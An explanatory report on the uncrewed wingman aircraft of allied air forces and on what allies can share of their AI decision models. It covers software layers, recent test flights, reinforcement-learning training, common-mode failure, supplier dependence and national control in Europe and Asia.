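# Shared AI decision models in allied air forces: interoperability, common failure and responsibility

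## Uncrewed wingmen, decision models and what allies can share

A wingman aircraft is an uncrewed combat jet that flies with a crewed fighter and carries out tasks that the fighter's pilot or another operator assigns. The US Air Force calls its version a Collaborative Combat Aircraft, or CCA. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Air Force Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA)* (2025) lists air-to-air and air-to-ground combat, electronic warfare, targeting and reconnaissance among the CCA's possible missions. Air Force officials have put the price at roughly a third of a crewed fighter's. A notional 2023 plan assumed two CCAs for each of about 500 advanced fighters. Stassis's *US Air Force F-22 pilot controls unmanned FQ-44 in flight* (2026) reports that the planned fleet is still 1,000 and that the service wants 500 of them ready for combat by 2032.

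Uncrewed wingmen bring more sensors and missiles to a fight, and no pilot is lost if one is destroyed. But the pilot of a single-seat fighter cannot also fly two other jets by hand, so the wingmen need software that takes a short order and works out the details. Allies who expect to fight together have good reasons to share some of that software. Their aircraft can then take orders from each other's pilots, and a small air force gets a capability it probably could not build alone. Dutch personnel attended a US exercise with collaborative combat aircraft (CCAs) in July 2026 while the two countries were working on semi-autonomous systems that can operate together, according to Military Embedded Systems' *Semi-autonomous combat aircraft tested in U.S. Air Force distributed operations exercise* (2026).

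The same commonality also creates a risk, because if five air forces fly the same software, a fault in it is present in all five fleets. The size of the gain and the risk depends on exactly what the allies share, and understanding the options requires knowing what software a wingman carries.

### The layers of software

Flight control is the lowest layer, which keeps the aircraft stable and moves its control surfaces and throttle. Air & Space Forces Magazine, in *Air Force Working with Collins, Shield AI to Build Autonomy Software* (2026), also groups taking off, landing and holding a planned path with flight control, under the name "flight autonomy".

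Mission autonomy sits above flight control and decides how the aircraft carries out its task. It contains the decision model, the part that turns what the aircraft senses into a tactical choice, such as turning towards an intruder or staying outside the range of its missiles. The rest does supporting work, such as merging sensor readings into one picture of who is where and planning routes around closed airspace.

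Mission autonomy software and the aircraft communicate through an interface, a fixed list of the messages that may pass between them. The software might send a heading, an altitude and a speed, and the aircraft might report its position, its fuel and any faults. If every manufacturer and software supplier keeps to the same list, a customer can in principle change the software without rebuilding the aircraft. The US government owns one such standard, the Autonomy Government Reference Architecture (A-GRA). In *Air Force validates open architecture, expands Collaborative Combat Aircraft ecosystem*, the U.S. Air Force presents its trials as showing that mission software need not depend on a particular airframe.

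A data link carries orders to the wingman and reports back. Jamming, distance or terrain can cut the link, which is one reason to have the aircraft make decisions on board. A remotely piloted drone that loses its link has nobody flying it, but a wingman with mission autonomy can continue with its last order or return to base, depending on what its designers and operators specified beforehand.

The pilot needs a way to give the orders, and providing one has proved harder than it sounds. In October 2025 an F-22 pilot used a tablet in the cockpit to direct an MQ-20, a General Atomics drone that stands in for future wingmen. Lockheed Martin (2025), whose engineers led the test, described the cockpit interface as simple and intuitive. However, SlashGear's *Unmanned Fighter Plays Wingman For F-22 Raptor Pilots* (2026) reports that a General Atomics vice president admitted that managing a tablet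 while flying a jet and operating its weapons is really hard. The admission seems more informative than Lockheed Martin's description, since General Atomics has an interest in the test looking good. A second test, in February 2026, replaced the tablet set-up with government autonomy software running on the F-22 itself and a dedicated interface for the pilot.

The last component is the mission data file, a threat library that an air force loads onto the aircraft before it flies. The software uses it to determine which radar a signal probably belongs to and how to respond. Air forces revise these files as adversaries change their equipment, so two wingmen with identical software but different files can react differently to the same radar.

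### One order, from cockpit to control surfaces

A US Navy test on 11 December 2025 illustrates the layers. The Navy flew two BQM-177As over the Point Mugu Sea Range in California. The BQM-177A is a subsonic target drone that usually imitates an anti-ship cruise missile, but here it served as a cheap substitute for a wingman that the Navy does not yet have. According to NAVAIR's *Navy demonstrates AI-enabled autonomy for future collaborative combat aircraft* (2026), Kratos built the drones, CTSI provided the mission planning and the pilot's interface, and the American company Shield AI provided the mission autonomy, a product called Hivemind.

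The two drones were the only real aircraft in the test. Shield AI's release, which ASDNews (2026) carried, describes the F/A-18 fighter as "virtual" and the intruders as "constructive". In military exercises, "virtual" usually means that a real person operates a simulated machine, and "constructive" that a computer simulates both the machine and its crew. If the release follows that usage, a person flew the simulated fighter and a computer controlled the intruders.

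The Navy's account does not include a log of the messages, but the functions of the parts give the likely order of events:

1. The F/A-18, as mission lead, directed the drones to defend designated patrol positions. The order named a task and a place and left the flying open.
2. Hivemind took the order and flew the drones accordingly.
3. Two simulated aircraft tried to enter the defended areas and threaten friendly forces. Hivemind chose manoeuvres to counter them.
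4. A further layer, the Advanced Vehicle Control Laws, turned those choices into flight control inputs. Naval Aviation News' *Navy Demonstrates AI Autonomy on BQM-177A Target* (2025) describes this layer as the translator between mission commands and the controls of the aircraft.

Humans chose the task and the positions, and the software determined how the drones moved once the intruders came. It presumably also determined how the two drones divided the work, since Shield AI describes their behaviour as coordinated. Shield AI (2025) reported that in an earlier flight, in August, the company and the Navy had checked that control could pass to Hivemind and that Hivemind worked with the control laws. The Navy had cleared the combination as safe to fly before that flight.

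A Navy official called this test the first autonomous mission "beyond the visual range" of the remote-control operator, meaning that the operator could not see the drone. The phrase can mislead because in air combat it normally describes a fight against an enemy too far away to see.

The test demonstrated tasking but was limited as a demonstration of combat. Simulated intruders give off no heat and reflect no radar, so Hivemind must have received their positions as data, and the drones did not have to find them with their own sensors. The Navy's account does not mention weapons or who would have authorised a shot. The releases also do not explain whether Hivemind's defensive behaviour came from training, hand-written rules or a mixture of the two.

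In a U.S. Air Force test in July 2026, a YFQ-44A, Anduril's Collaborative Combat Aircraft, fired an AIM-120 air-to-air missile at a digital target over the Mojave Desert. According to the Air Force's *Air Force conducts live-fire test for Collaborative Combat Aircraft program*, earlier trials had checked the data link between aircraft and weapon to ensure that the aircraft executed operator commands precisely. An Anduril executive quoted by TWZ (2026) said that in the live shot the company's software took in a target track and an operator then tasked the aircraft. Air Data News reports the Air Force's position that the YFQ-44A may not use weapons independently, that a human decides whether to release a missile, and that the aircraft performs the engagement within limits the human has set.

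Many public demonstrations show semi-autonomous flight under human command. In February 2026, General Atomics flew its YFQ-42A with mission software from Collins Aerospace for more than four hours, and a person on the ground sent it mission-level commands, as Taylor reported in *Semi-autonomous Collaborative Combat Aircraft flight conducted using mission autonomy software*. In October an F-22 pilot gave a YFQ-44A similarly broad instructions. The formation flight of several CCAs later that month, which UA.News relayed in *US Air Force semi-autonomous drones fly in formation for the first time*, showed more advanced coordination, though Shield AI did not disclose how many aircraft took part.

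Governments also classify much about the models. The US Air Force announced in 2024 that five companies were working on mission autonomy for the CCA but withheld their names on security grounds. It confirmed two of them only in February 2026. Airforce Technology's *F-22 directs YFQ-44A drone in airborne autonomy test* notes that the service did not disclose the manoeuvres or details of the software used in the October flight with the F-22. Outsiders cannot learn from these announcements what data a model was trained on or how often it errs, and an ally may not learn much more without a formal agreement.

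### How engineers build a decision model

The oldest method is to write tactics as rules. A common way to organise them is a behaviour tree, a branching list of conditions and actions that the computer runs through many times a second. A tree for defending a patrol position might first check fuel and send the aircraft home if it is low. Otherwise, the tree checks for an incoming missile and evades it if there is one. If there is no missile, it checks for an intruder in the defended area and intercepts any it finds. If none of these conditions holds, the aircraft keeps patrolling. An engineer can trace why the aircraft turned. But someone has to think of every branch, and if an opponent does something unforeseen, the aircraft follows whichever branch happens to fit.

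Reinforcement learning replaces the written tactics with practice. Engineers build a simulator, let a model (usually a neural network) control an aircraft in it, and define a reward, for example plus one for a kill and minus one for a loss. The model tries actions, and a training algorithm shifts its parameters towards those that earned more. The quantity that the algorithm tries to raise is the expected value of

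r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where rₜ is the reward at step t, and γ is a number slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The choice of γ matters a good deal here. At ten decisions a second and γ = 0.99, a hit ten seconds away counts for about 37 per cent of an immediate one, and a hit a minute away for about a quarter of one per cent. A long-range missile may need that minute. Settings that suit a close dogfight could therefore produce a model whose training barely registers whether its distant shots hit.

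In self-play, the model can train against a copy of itself in the simulator, so its opponent improves as it does. The main hope, given in *Autonomous Agent for Beyond Visual Range Air Combat* (2023), a proposal for a simulated fighter agent, is that self-play will generate tactics that nobody has taught. But if the simulator makes enemy missiles a little too slow, the model may well learn tactics that work only against slow missiles.

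In practice, developers mix the methods. In August 2020 the US research agency DARPA held the AlphaDogfight Trials, a simulated dogfighting tournament whose entries ranged from pure rules to pure machine learning. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* (2021) describes one entry that combined several policies, trained for different phases of a dogfight, with another policy trained to choose among them at each moment. A prospective partner therefore can't tell much from the label "AI pilot" about which methods a system uses.

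A model that wins in simulation must then fly a real aircraft, where the air, sensors and delays differ somewhat from the simulator's. The first well-documented attempts with a fighter used the US Air Force Test Pilot School's X-62A, a heavily modified two-seat F-16 that can imitate the handling of other aircraft. In December 2022 four teams loaded their models onto it for flights with a safety pilot on board. In DARPA's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023), the programme manager reported no major issues but "some differences compared to simulation-based results", which he had expected.

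In September 2023 the X-62A flew against a crewed F-16. The test team began with defensive set-ups, moved on to offensive ones, and ended with nose-to-nose passes in which the aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour, an officer of the school said in a video quoted by DefenseScoop (2024). Edwards Air Force Base reports more than 100,000 changed lines of flight-critical software over 21 test flights, or nearly 5,000 lines per flight. This gives some idea of how much work it takes to get from a good simulator score to a safe aircraft.

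These were mostly dogfights, which *A survey of air combat behavior modeling using machine learning* (2024) describes as broadly a geometrical problem within the physical limits of aircraft and pilots. It says air combat has gradually shifted to longer ranges, where much more depends on sensors and missiles. According to *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025), by a US Air Force test pilot, the X-62A programme also left out real sensors, contested environments, uncooperative adversaries and any mission other than air-to-air combat.

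### Centaur on the Gripen

Flights over the Baltic Sea in 2025 filled one or two of those gaps. The flights used Centaur, a decision model for long-range air combat that the German company Helsing trained by reinforcement learning with self-play. The Swedish manufacturer Saab put it on a Gripen E fighter under a contract from Sweden's defence procurement agency. The work took about six months from when the scenario was first defined. It started with training and testing on Gripen simulation data, and three flights followed between 28 May and 3 June.

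TWZ's *Saab's Gripen Tests AI In Long-Range Air-To-Air Engagements* (2025) gives the fullest account. On the third flight, Centaur faced a crewed Gripen D in engagements that started from different distances, speeds and angles. An airborne early-warning aircraft sent both sides extra targeting data, and in some runs the testers switched off the command-and-control data to see how well the model performed without it. The missiles were simulated. Unlike the Navy's drones, Centaur flew against a physical opponent and used the Gripen's own sensors.

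According to the companies' statements, the pilot switched Centaur on and could take back control at any time. Centaur flew the manoeuvres and, as Saab (2025) put it, cued the pilot to fire. The pilot still decided whether to shoot, but Centaur's cue determined when he made that decision, and a pilot who has not flown the approach may have little basis for refusing.

Helsing (2025) says the model has "human-level capabilities" and gathers decades of experience in as little as 24 hours, while a company vice president told reporters that it gathers about 50 pilot-years in a few hours. Fifty pilot-years could mean some 438,000 hours of calendar time, or 10,000 hours of flying if a fighter pilot flies, say, 200 hours a year. Both figures measure how much the model practised, but they don't measure how closely the simulator resembled a real fight. Helsing's release doesn't report how many fights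 the model won or lost. Saab's test pilot said that a human could no longer assume they would beat such an opponent, which is some evidence, though it is one professional's impression after three flights.

The Air Force Research Laboratory had already flown AI models in a real fighter, the X-62A, in December 2022, when they fought beyond visual range against a simulated adversary. Centaur added a real opponent and a short time from idea to flight on a standard aircraft. The speed probably matters more to allies. If a supplier can put a new model on an existing fighter in half a year, countries may have to decide sooner than their procurement plans assume whether to share one.

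### Five things that allies can share

The loosest arrangement is a shared interface, where the partners agree only on the messages. One country's fighter can then order another country's wingman to defend a position, while the software that carries out the order may be entirely national.

Allies share more when they use a common toolkit, a supplier's software development kit that gives each country the same base on which to build its own mission autonomy. According to Mobility Engineering's *Air Force Validates Software Architecture for Collaborative Combat Aircraft Program*, the consortium behind A-GRA produced such a kit alongside the interface standard, and companies use it to write software with specific behaviours. These behaviours can differ between countries, but an error in the common base can reach every country's software.

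Countries can also buy from the same supplier without buying the same product. Shield AI's Hivemind has flown on the U.S. Navy's aerial targets and, in Spain, on the Hornet, an interceptor drone made by Destinus. Shield AI (2026) quotes Destinus's chief technology officer as stressing that his company kept its own flight control architecture and its authority over the design. Neither company says whether the Hornet carries any of the trained parameters that flew in California. A common interface also allows for several suppliers, as with the six mission autonomy vendors the U.S. Air Force brought in through its June 2026 contracts.

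Allies share most closely when they use the same trained model. Each aircraft carries the same file of parameters, so the same inputs and settings lead to the same choice, or to the same odds of each choice if the model has a random element. Partners gain a wingman whose behaviour they can all learn to predict. They also take on any blind spots left by the training, which are hard to find by inspection because a neural network, unlike a behaviour tree, has no branches to read through.

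Countries can share mission data whether or not they share the other four. If two countries with separate models load the same threat library, one wrong entry can cause errors in both models. Countries with the same model can also load different libraries, in which case aircraft that appear identical may differ in whether they classify a radar as hostile.

### Common-mode failure and single points of failure

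People who assess such arrangements worry about two kinds of failure, which are easy to confuse because both start from a single cause. In a common-mode failure, several aircraft fail at once because they share a fault. If the software on the Navy's two drones could not detect intruders at very low altitude, for example, one such intruder would get past both, and adding a third drone with the same software would not help.

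A single point of failure is one component, organisation or permission whose loss stops the whole system. In the same test, the F/A-18 was the only mission lead. If it had dropped out with nobody ready to take over, the drones could not have received a new task from a lead, even if both aircraft had been working perfectly.

The remedies differ as well. An identical spare protects against a single point of failure, so a second fighter with the authority to lead would have been enough. An identical spare does not help with a common-mode failure because it has the same fault. The partners need something that fails on different occasions, such as a second model built by another team with different training data. Measurements are needed to establish whether two separately built models do fail on different occasions.

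## Choosing what to share: interface, toolkit, supplier or trained model

A defence ministry normally has to decide what to share before anyone has taken such measurements. The decision is hard to reverse because it determines which contracts the ministry signs and whose permission it needs to change its own aircraft. Sharing more tends to be cheaper and faster, because a ministry that takes over a finished model avoids most of the development bill. Sharing less leaves each air force freer to make modifications, because a change that suits one may spoil a shared product for the others. It is harder to say whether pooled testing and bargaining power favour sharing more or less, and the answer depends a good deal on the details of each arrangement.

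### A common interface

Sharing an interface requires the least of the partners. The US standard, A-GRA, separates flight autonomy from mission autonomy. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Anduril CCA Switches AI Pilots Midflight*, this lets engineers update the mission software often without putting the aircraft's basic safety in doubt.

In February 2026 the U.S. Air Force said it was trying the standard on two aircraft, with Collins Aerospace's software flying on General Atomics' YFQ-42A and Shield AI's Hivemind on Anduril's YFQ-44A. On 24 February the YFQ-44A took off and flew to a designated point, where Hivemind took over and completed a set of test tasks. The aircraft then switched in flight to Anduril's own mission autonomy software, Lattice, which repeated the tasks before the landing.

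A standard interface reduces the number of connections engineers have to build. The US programme has two types of aircraft and six approved suppliers of mission autonomy, so without a standard engineers would need 12 connections, one for each pairing. With a standard, each type of aircraft and each supplier has to meet it once, which makes eight. If Australia's MQ-28 joined, it would add six custom connections without the standard and only one with it. For *a* types of aircraft and *s* suppliers, engineers need *a × s* connections without the standard and *a + s* with it, so the standard saves more work as more allies adopt it.

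Testing does not shrink in the same way, because somebody still has to check that each pairing flies properly. Anduril's release on the February flight, *YFQ-44A Flies with Mission Autonomy Software from Anduril & Shield AI* (ASDNews, 2026), credits A-GRA with making the work fast, but it also describes engineers from both companies working together for several months on simulations and then hardware tests. The flights of early 2026 covered three of the 12 pairings, each with a different software product, so they did not show any one product working on both types of aircraft. The Air Force's claim that software can move easily between aircraft is plausible, but these flights don't establish it.

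Partners who share an aircraft also share whatever lies below the interface. A YFQ-42A crashed shortly after take-off on 6 April 2026. General Atomics blamed the crash on an autopilot error about the aircraft's weight and centre of gravity, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force picks Anduril, General Atomics to build first operational CCA drones*. Test flights of the type stopped for about six weeks while the company corrected the software. An ally flying its own mission autonomy on that type would presumably have had to stop as well.

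*Common Standard Opens Up CCA Sharing Between Australia, U.S.* (Trimble, 2026) reports that the US office managing the CCA programme gave its reference architecture to Australia, where Boeing builds the MQ-28 wingman. The aim is for American and Australian pilots to be able to take turns directing the same aircraft. In December 2025 an MQ-28 fired an AIM-120 missile at a flying target, using software and hardware that the Boeing director who runs the MQ-28 programme calls "GRA-aligned", a looser term than "compliant". Defense Daily's *In Recent Tests, MQ-28 Fires SDB, YFQ-42 Shoots AMRAAM* reports that Boeing, the US Navy and the Australian air force later worked together on a test in California in which the MQ-28 released a small guided bomb.

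If allies share only an interface, each country can write its own tactics and keep them secret, but it must also find, pay for and test its own software. That may be all a ministry with a strong software industry wants. A small air force without such an industry is left with an interface and no software to connect to it.

### One supplier for most of the fleet

An open interface permits many suppliers, but a buyer can still come to rely on one. The US programme is deliberately moving towards relying on one. The U.S. Air Force announced in *Air Force advances future of air superiority with CCA contracts* that it had signed six-year contracts on 17 June 2026 with Anduril, General Atomics, Lockheed Martin, Northrop Grumman, Collins Aerospace and Shield AI. It then funded three of them, Anduril, Collins and Shield AI, to compete for the first batch of aircraft.

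The competition has two phases of six months. After the first, the Air Force will assess how close each product is to operational use and keep one or two suppliers, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Selects Both General Atomics and Anduril for CCA Production*. It plans to choose a single primary supplier by summer 2027. Shephard's *US Air Force CCA programme to achieve multiple milestones* reports that Timothy Helfrich, the officer in charge of buying fighters and advanced aircraft, said on 28 September 2026 that the service was "getting close" to narrowing the field. The first phase ends in mid-December, and by early December the Air Force did not appear to have announced which suppliers would continue. Shield AI has claimed two firsts for the programme, according to Defense Daily's *Hivemind Enabled Drone Teaming for USAF CCA Last Month, Shield AI Says*, but a competitor's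 own announcements are weak evidence of who is ahead.

A single main supplier has advantages, because pilots have only one style of wingman to learn and testers have only one product to examine. The Air Force has also kept some bargaining power. It will pay the full licence fee only if the software gives operators what they need, and it may order licences from any of the six companies during the six years. Helfrich told reporters that the service also plans a large fly-off after three years to decide whether to stay with the current winner.

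Anduril's history is the best evidence that a losing supplier can return. The company learned in mid-2025 that the Air Force had not selected it for the next stage of software prototypes, according to Prus, in *U.S. Air Force selects Anduril Lattice mission autonomy software*. It rebuilt Lattice with its own money, first flew the new version on the YFQ-44A in February 2026 and was among the three funded companies by June. A closed design would have made this much harder. But Anduril also makes the YFQ-44A, so it still had an aircraft to fly its software on after it was not selected. A European software firm would probably have to borrow one from a competitor.

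The winner's advantage is likely to grow after 2027. Each flight will give it more data on how its software behaves, and pilots will build their habits around that behaviour. The other companies will have to pay engineers to maintain a product that nobody is buying, hoping to win a fly-off around 2029. If they give up, the right to order their licences will be worth little. A-GRA therefore seems to protect better against dependence on an aircraft maker than against dependence on a software supplier.

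Allies have less influence over this choice than the US Air Force does. The Air Force, Navy, Marine Corps and Special Operations Command have agreed on a common baseline for autonomy, the reference architecture and the data link, according to Aviation Week's *USAF Awards CCA Production Contracts To Anduril, General Atomics* (2026). The 2027 winner could become the default for all four, and a country that expects to fight beside them would have a strong reason to buy the same product. It might then share a supplier without having decided to. Owning both types of American wingman would do little to prevent a common failure if both carry the winner's software, because an error in the decision model would be present in both.

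A ministry in this position can still negotiate. The most valuable terms would probably be the right to order a licence from another company in the pool and the right to test that company's software on the ministry's own aircraft before it needs to switch. Several small buyers would have more bargaining power if they asked for these terms together, though they would also tie themselves more closely to one another's preferences.

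### A toolkit with national software on top

A toolkit suits a country that wants its own mission autonomy but lacks the resources to build it from scratch. Shield AI sells one called Hivemind Enterprise. Shephard's *Eurosatory 2026* (2026) lists Korea Aerospace Industries, Singapore's ST Engineering and Taiwan's National Chung-Shan Institute of Science and Technology among the organisations building on it, and Mitsubishi Heavy Industries has used it in Japan.

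Speed is the main selling point. Terrill (2026), in *Shield AI software cuts autonomous flight development to six weeks*, reports Shield AI's claim that Honeywell Aerospace reached autonomous flight in six weeks instead of 54. Shephard gives under six weeks for an uncrewed boat and eight weeks for Ukrainian attack drones. These figures come from Shield AI and measure the time to get the software running on a vehicle. An air force also has to develop tactics and make sure they work.

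In the Japanese case, Shield AI (2026) announced that it and Mitsubishi had completed flight tests in under 60 days on a drone called ARMD. In the first flight, Hivemind used behaviour learned by reinforcement learning to chase a virtual object. In the second, on another ARMD, it pursued the object more aggressively. Majumdar's *MHI, Shield AI partner to test UAV autonomy* reports Mitsubishi's dates. Development started in September 2025, the first flight was in November and the second was in December. The second flight therefore came at least 62 days after development started (30 September to 1 December), so the 60 days presumably run only to the first flight.

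ARMD is also very small, with a take-off weight of 20 kilograms and a wingspan of 2.5 metres, and its target existed only in software. Putting Hivemind on the fighter-sized YFQ-44A took several months of joint engineering, even with both sides built to the same standard. The flights are decent evidence that the toolkit saves preparatory work, but weak evidence of how soon Japan could field a combat wingman with it.

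A Mitsubishi director said the saving came from replacing the company's own development environment, which had taken considerable effort to maintain. Mitsubishi had built it from several open-source products and used it to write code, train models, evaluate them in simulation and test them on hardware before installation. With Hivemind Enterprise, its engineers could spend more of their time on mission autonomy.

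His explanation also indicates that nationally owned models could still share errors. If the toolkit provides the training and simulation environment, every country that uses it depends on the same assumptions about how aircraft, sensors and missiles behave, unless it replaces them with its own. An error in those assumptions would affect both a Japanese model and a Singaporean one, even if the two teams shared no code.

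Improvements also spread through a shared toolkit. In February 2026 Shield AI reported that it had refined the toolkit within six months in response to feedback from Singapore's air force and Defence Science and Technology Agency. Other customers presumably benefit when they receive these changes.

#### What "sovereign" covers

Shield AI's president, Brandon Tseng, said that Singapore was on a path to "true sovereign autonomy", which he defined as the ability to develop and field its own AI pilots across its platforms. The chief executive of the Singaporean agency was more modest. He said that building the ability to develop and field mission autonomy independently was a priority and "an important step forward", but that the agency would continue to use products from the market.

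Tseng's definition is about skill, so a country could meet it and still depend on the supplier to correct the base or to permit its continued use. Shephard writes that the partners' intellectual property remains "sovereign", which is a claim about who owns the software they write. A ministry that wants control in wartime also needs to be able to retrain a model, rebuild the complete software and load it onto an aircraft when the supplier can't be reached or won't help. Access to the base's source code would help a good deal, as would a copy of the simulator that runs on national computers.

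These customers' demonstrations have been limited so far. Singapore has shown autonomous search and rescue, according to Shephard, and is working towards flights with crewed aircraft. Taiwan's demonstration used an uncrewed boat. Shephard does not describe a flight by Korea Aerospace Industries. These are useful first projects for teams learning to build autonomy, but none is close to a wingman fighting at long range with national tactics.

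The toolkit still looks like a reasonable compromise for many middle-sized air forces. It costs less than building everything, and engineers trained on it gain experience that would help if the country later changed supplier. But it adds less diversity than it appears to, and a country should not count its toolkit-built model as an independent backup for an ally's until somebody has compared the two models' errors.

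### Exchanging the trained model

Sharing a trained model gives the greatest benefit in testing. Suppose five air forces each test their own model in 200 engagements and see no failures. If a model's true failure rate is *p*, the chance of 200 clean runs is (1 − *p*)²⁰⁰, which falls to 5 per cent when *p* is about 1.5 per cent. Each country can therefore rule out only failure rates above about 1.5 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence. If all five test the same model and pool their results, they have 1,000 clean runs and can rule out rates above about 0.3 per cent.

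The calculation makes the strong assumptions that the runs are independent and resemble real combat. It also holds only while everyone keeps the same model. Once one country retrains its copy to suit its own tactics, the earlier test results no longer apply to that copy without further work. Partners therefore have to trade freedom to modify the model against the benefits of pooled testing. They can ease this trade-off by freezing the common model and letting each country adjust only the limits around it, such as how close the aircraft may go to a threat, though different settings need some testing too.

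Australia, Britain and the United States have exchanged trained models under AUKUS, their security partnership. At Upavon in southern England on 28 April 2023, the three countries put jointly developed AI on each other's uncrewed aircraft for a surveillance mission, according to the Australian Department of Defence's *AUKUS partners demonstrate advanced capabilities AI trial* (2023). The department says that exchanging models between national aircraft and retraining models live on the aircraft during flight were both world firsts.

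The shared models did a different job from a wingman's decision model. According to Janes, they detected and tracked military targets in real time. The trial used two types of small uncrewed aircraft and several armoured vehicles, some of them presumably as targets. A detection model labels what it finds in an image, for example as a "tank", and that label means much the same on any aircraft with a similar camera. A decision model's output is a manoeuvre or a recommendation to fire. How good that output is depends on how tightly the aircraft can turn and how far its missiles reach, so a model trained for one wingman might perform badly on another.

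The live retraining lets a model adapt to unfamiliar terrain or a repainted vehicle within the same mission. But aircraft in a shared fleet that start the day with identical models can finish it with different ones. Partners that permit this need to record each change, or they will lose track of which tests apply to which aircraft.

Japan and the United States are working closer to the tactical decision. On 22 December 2023, their defence ministries signed an arrangement for research called Overwhelming Response through Collaborative Autonomy. The U.S. Air Force's *Japan MoD, US DoD sign joint agreement for AI, UAS research* says the two governments expect to use the resulting AI on uncrewed aircraft that will accompany Japan's next fighter. A Japanese document quoted in The Aviationist's *Japan Tests Subaru's Drones in MUM-T and Autonomous Flight Trials* (2025) confirms that the research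 applies AI to the decisions of uncrewed aircraft and has been under way since December 2023.

In September 2025 the United States and Japan added a project called SAMURAI on runtime assurance, in which a simpler, separately verified monitor overrides the decision model when it is about to break a fixed safety limit. According to the U.S. Air Force's *US, Japan formalize SAMURAI project arrangement to advance AI safety*, the results are meant to inform later work with next-generation fighters. By sharing the monitor, the two countries could keep different decision models and still agree on the limits that neither may cross, although a fault in the monitor would affect both.

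Both projects are research, and their announcements don't commit either country to flying the other's model in combat. AUKUS has shown that allies can move a trained recognition model from one country's aircraft to another's. For tactical decisions, the public evidence shows only joint development.

### Why allies hold back data

The political obstacles to sharing may be greater than the engineering ones. Lin-Greenberg (2020), in *Allies and Artificial Intelligence*, argues that AI makes old difficulties of alliance warfare worse, and his argument centres on data. Allies have long exchanged finished intelligence, such as a briefing that identifies a missile site without revealing how it was found. Training a model takes raw data in far larger quantities. Raw images and intercepted signals can reveal what a country's sensors can detect and what they miss.

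Governments also worry about how a partner will use what they share. Lin-Greenberg gives the example of Turkey, which may have used intelligence shared for operations against Islamic State to strike Kurdish forces in northern Syria. Governments that are willing to share still face practical problems, because data sits on many separate networks in incompatible formats and some of it belongs to the contractors who built the sensors. The US military has struggled to move data between its own services, so moving it between allies is likely to be harder.

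Another reason to share more is that a common model or toolkit would bring allies with little AI closer to the rest. In the 1999 air war over Kosovo, many NATO members had few precision-guided weapons, and a handful of allies did most of the bombing. Lin-Greenberg expects AI to open similar gaps, with the better-equipped members complaining that the others don't contribute enough. But pooling also carries a security risk, because an adversary can corrupt the data of the least protected member and the damage can spread through the alliance.

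Public opinion could limit what a government does with a shared system after buying it. Lin-Greenberg cites a survey in which 74 per cent of South Koreans and 72 per cent of Germans opposed lethal autonomous weapons, compared with 52 per cent of Americans. The survey doesn't directly measure opposition to current wingmen, which leave the decision to fire to a human, but it suggests that allies with identical software may face different pressure over how to use it.

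Events since 2020 have weakened the argument in one respect. The AUKUS trial showed that three governments could build and exchange models together, though they are unusually close intelligence partners and the task was surveillance. A model trained by reinforcement learning, such as Helsing's Centaur, which learned long-range combat in simulation, also doesn't need an archive of allied images to learn how to manoeuvre. But its simulator needs figures for the range of friendly missiles and the performance of enemy radars. These are among air forces' most closely guarded secrets, so the sensitive information may just be in the simulator instead of the training data.

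The obstacle affects each arrangement differently. Partners that share only an interface need to exchange hardly any of this material. A shared toolkit lets each country train on its own data at home. A shared model requires the partners either to pool what they know or to let one country train the model while the others accept it without seeing everything that went into it. The second option is faster, which probably explains why a dominant ally would find it easier to offer a finished model than a joint one.

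### National control in Europe and the Dutch decision

Many European buyers want to avoid that position. Shephard's *Loyal wingman programmes gather pace* names technological sovereignty as a key consideration in European plans for combat drones, alongside cost and operational flexibility. At the Berlin air show in June 2026, Stephanie Lingemann, who heads Helsing's air business, said that the AI agent, "the brain of these systems", had to be under sovereign control (Aeronautics Magazine, *Collaborative Combat Aircraft Take Center Stage as Europe Rearms Wingman Drone Fleets*). Helsing sells such an agent, and Shield AI also uses the word "sovereign" to sell an American toolkit in Asia.

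The argument still has substance, because a country that controls its model can change tactics overnight when an enemy changes its radars, without showing the new tactics to anyone. It also avoids a foreign veto over updates, which has been a concern with the F-35. The rival approaches are competing in Germany, which wants up to 400 combat drones by 2029. Helsing offers its CA-1 Europa. Airbus offers the Ravenstorm, which uses the company's own AI system, MARS, but will not be ready until the early 2030s. Boeing has joined the German company Rheinmetall to offer the MQ-28.

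Airbus also proposes a European version of an American drone, the Kratos Valkyrie, for 2029. If it carries European mission autonomy software, Germany would get an aircraft early without giving up control of the decision model. That division would be sensible because an airframe reveals less about a country's tactics than the software does. Germany would still depend on an American design for the aircraft.

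National control doesn't guarantee that the software works. Aeronautics Magazine reports that in January 2026 Ukraine and Germany paused further orders of Helsing's HX-2, a drone that searches for a target and then crashes into it. In battlefield trials, its targeting and navigation had failed when jamming blocked satellite signals. The HX-2 is much simpler than a wingman, and jamming in Ukraine is severe. Still, a country that relies on a national supplier has to discover such problems largely on its own, while users of a common product can learn from each other's failures.

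The Future Combat Air System (FCAS) shows how ownership disputes can damage a shared programme. In June 2026 Germany, France and Spain shelved its crewed fighter after Dassault and Airbus failed to agree on how to divide work and intellectual property. The governments promised to keep the wingmen and the "Combat Cloud", a network that would connect them with other aircraft. Software may be easier to divide than a fighter, because each country can own a separate part behind an agreed interface. But the partners will still have to settle who owns the common parts and who may alter them.

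Britain, Italy and Japan face a similar question in the Global Combat Air Programme (GCAP), which aims to deliver a crewed fighter by 2035. Freedom to modify would let each country change its own aircraft's software, including the part that directs wingmen, without waiting for the other two. However, Japan is developing the wingmen's AI with the United States for use beside this fighter, as Janes reports in *Japan to develop AI with US for 'Loyal Wingman' UAVs*. A change to the link between fighter and wingman could therefore require talks with Washington as well as with London and Rome. The partners would benefit from putting the wingman's decision model behind an interface that Japan can change on its own side.

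In April 2026 the Netherlands instead became the first ally to commit money to the US CCA programme, ordering two aircraft. They will fly from Nellis Air Force Base in Nevada, where Dutch personnel will work with the American unit that develops ways of using CCAs. The U.S. Air Force's *USAF, Netherlands formalize partnership on Collaborative Combat Aircraft development* describes joint work on autonomy that does not depend on a particular aircraft and uses an open architecture.

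With two aircraft beside a planned American purchase of more than 150, the Dutch have very little influence as a customer, but they will see how the software behaves and what American pilots complain about before they have to buy a fleet. Most European governments won't have that chance. If the Netherlands later prefers a European wingman, it will have lost little and will know better what to ask for. The danger is that Dutch crews grow so used to the product chosen in 2027 that the Netherlands becomes reluctant to replace it, even though the open architecture allows it to.

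### Who shares which layer

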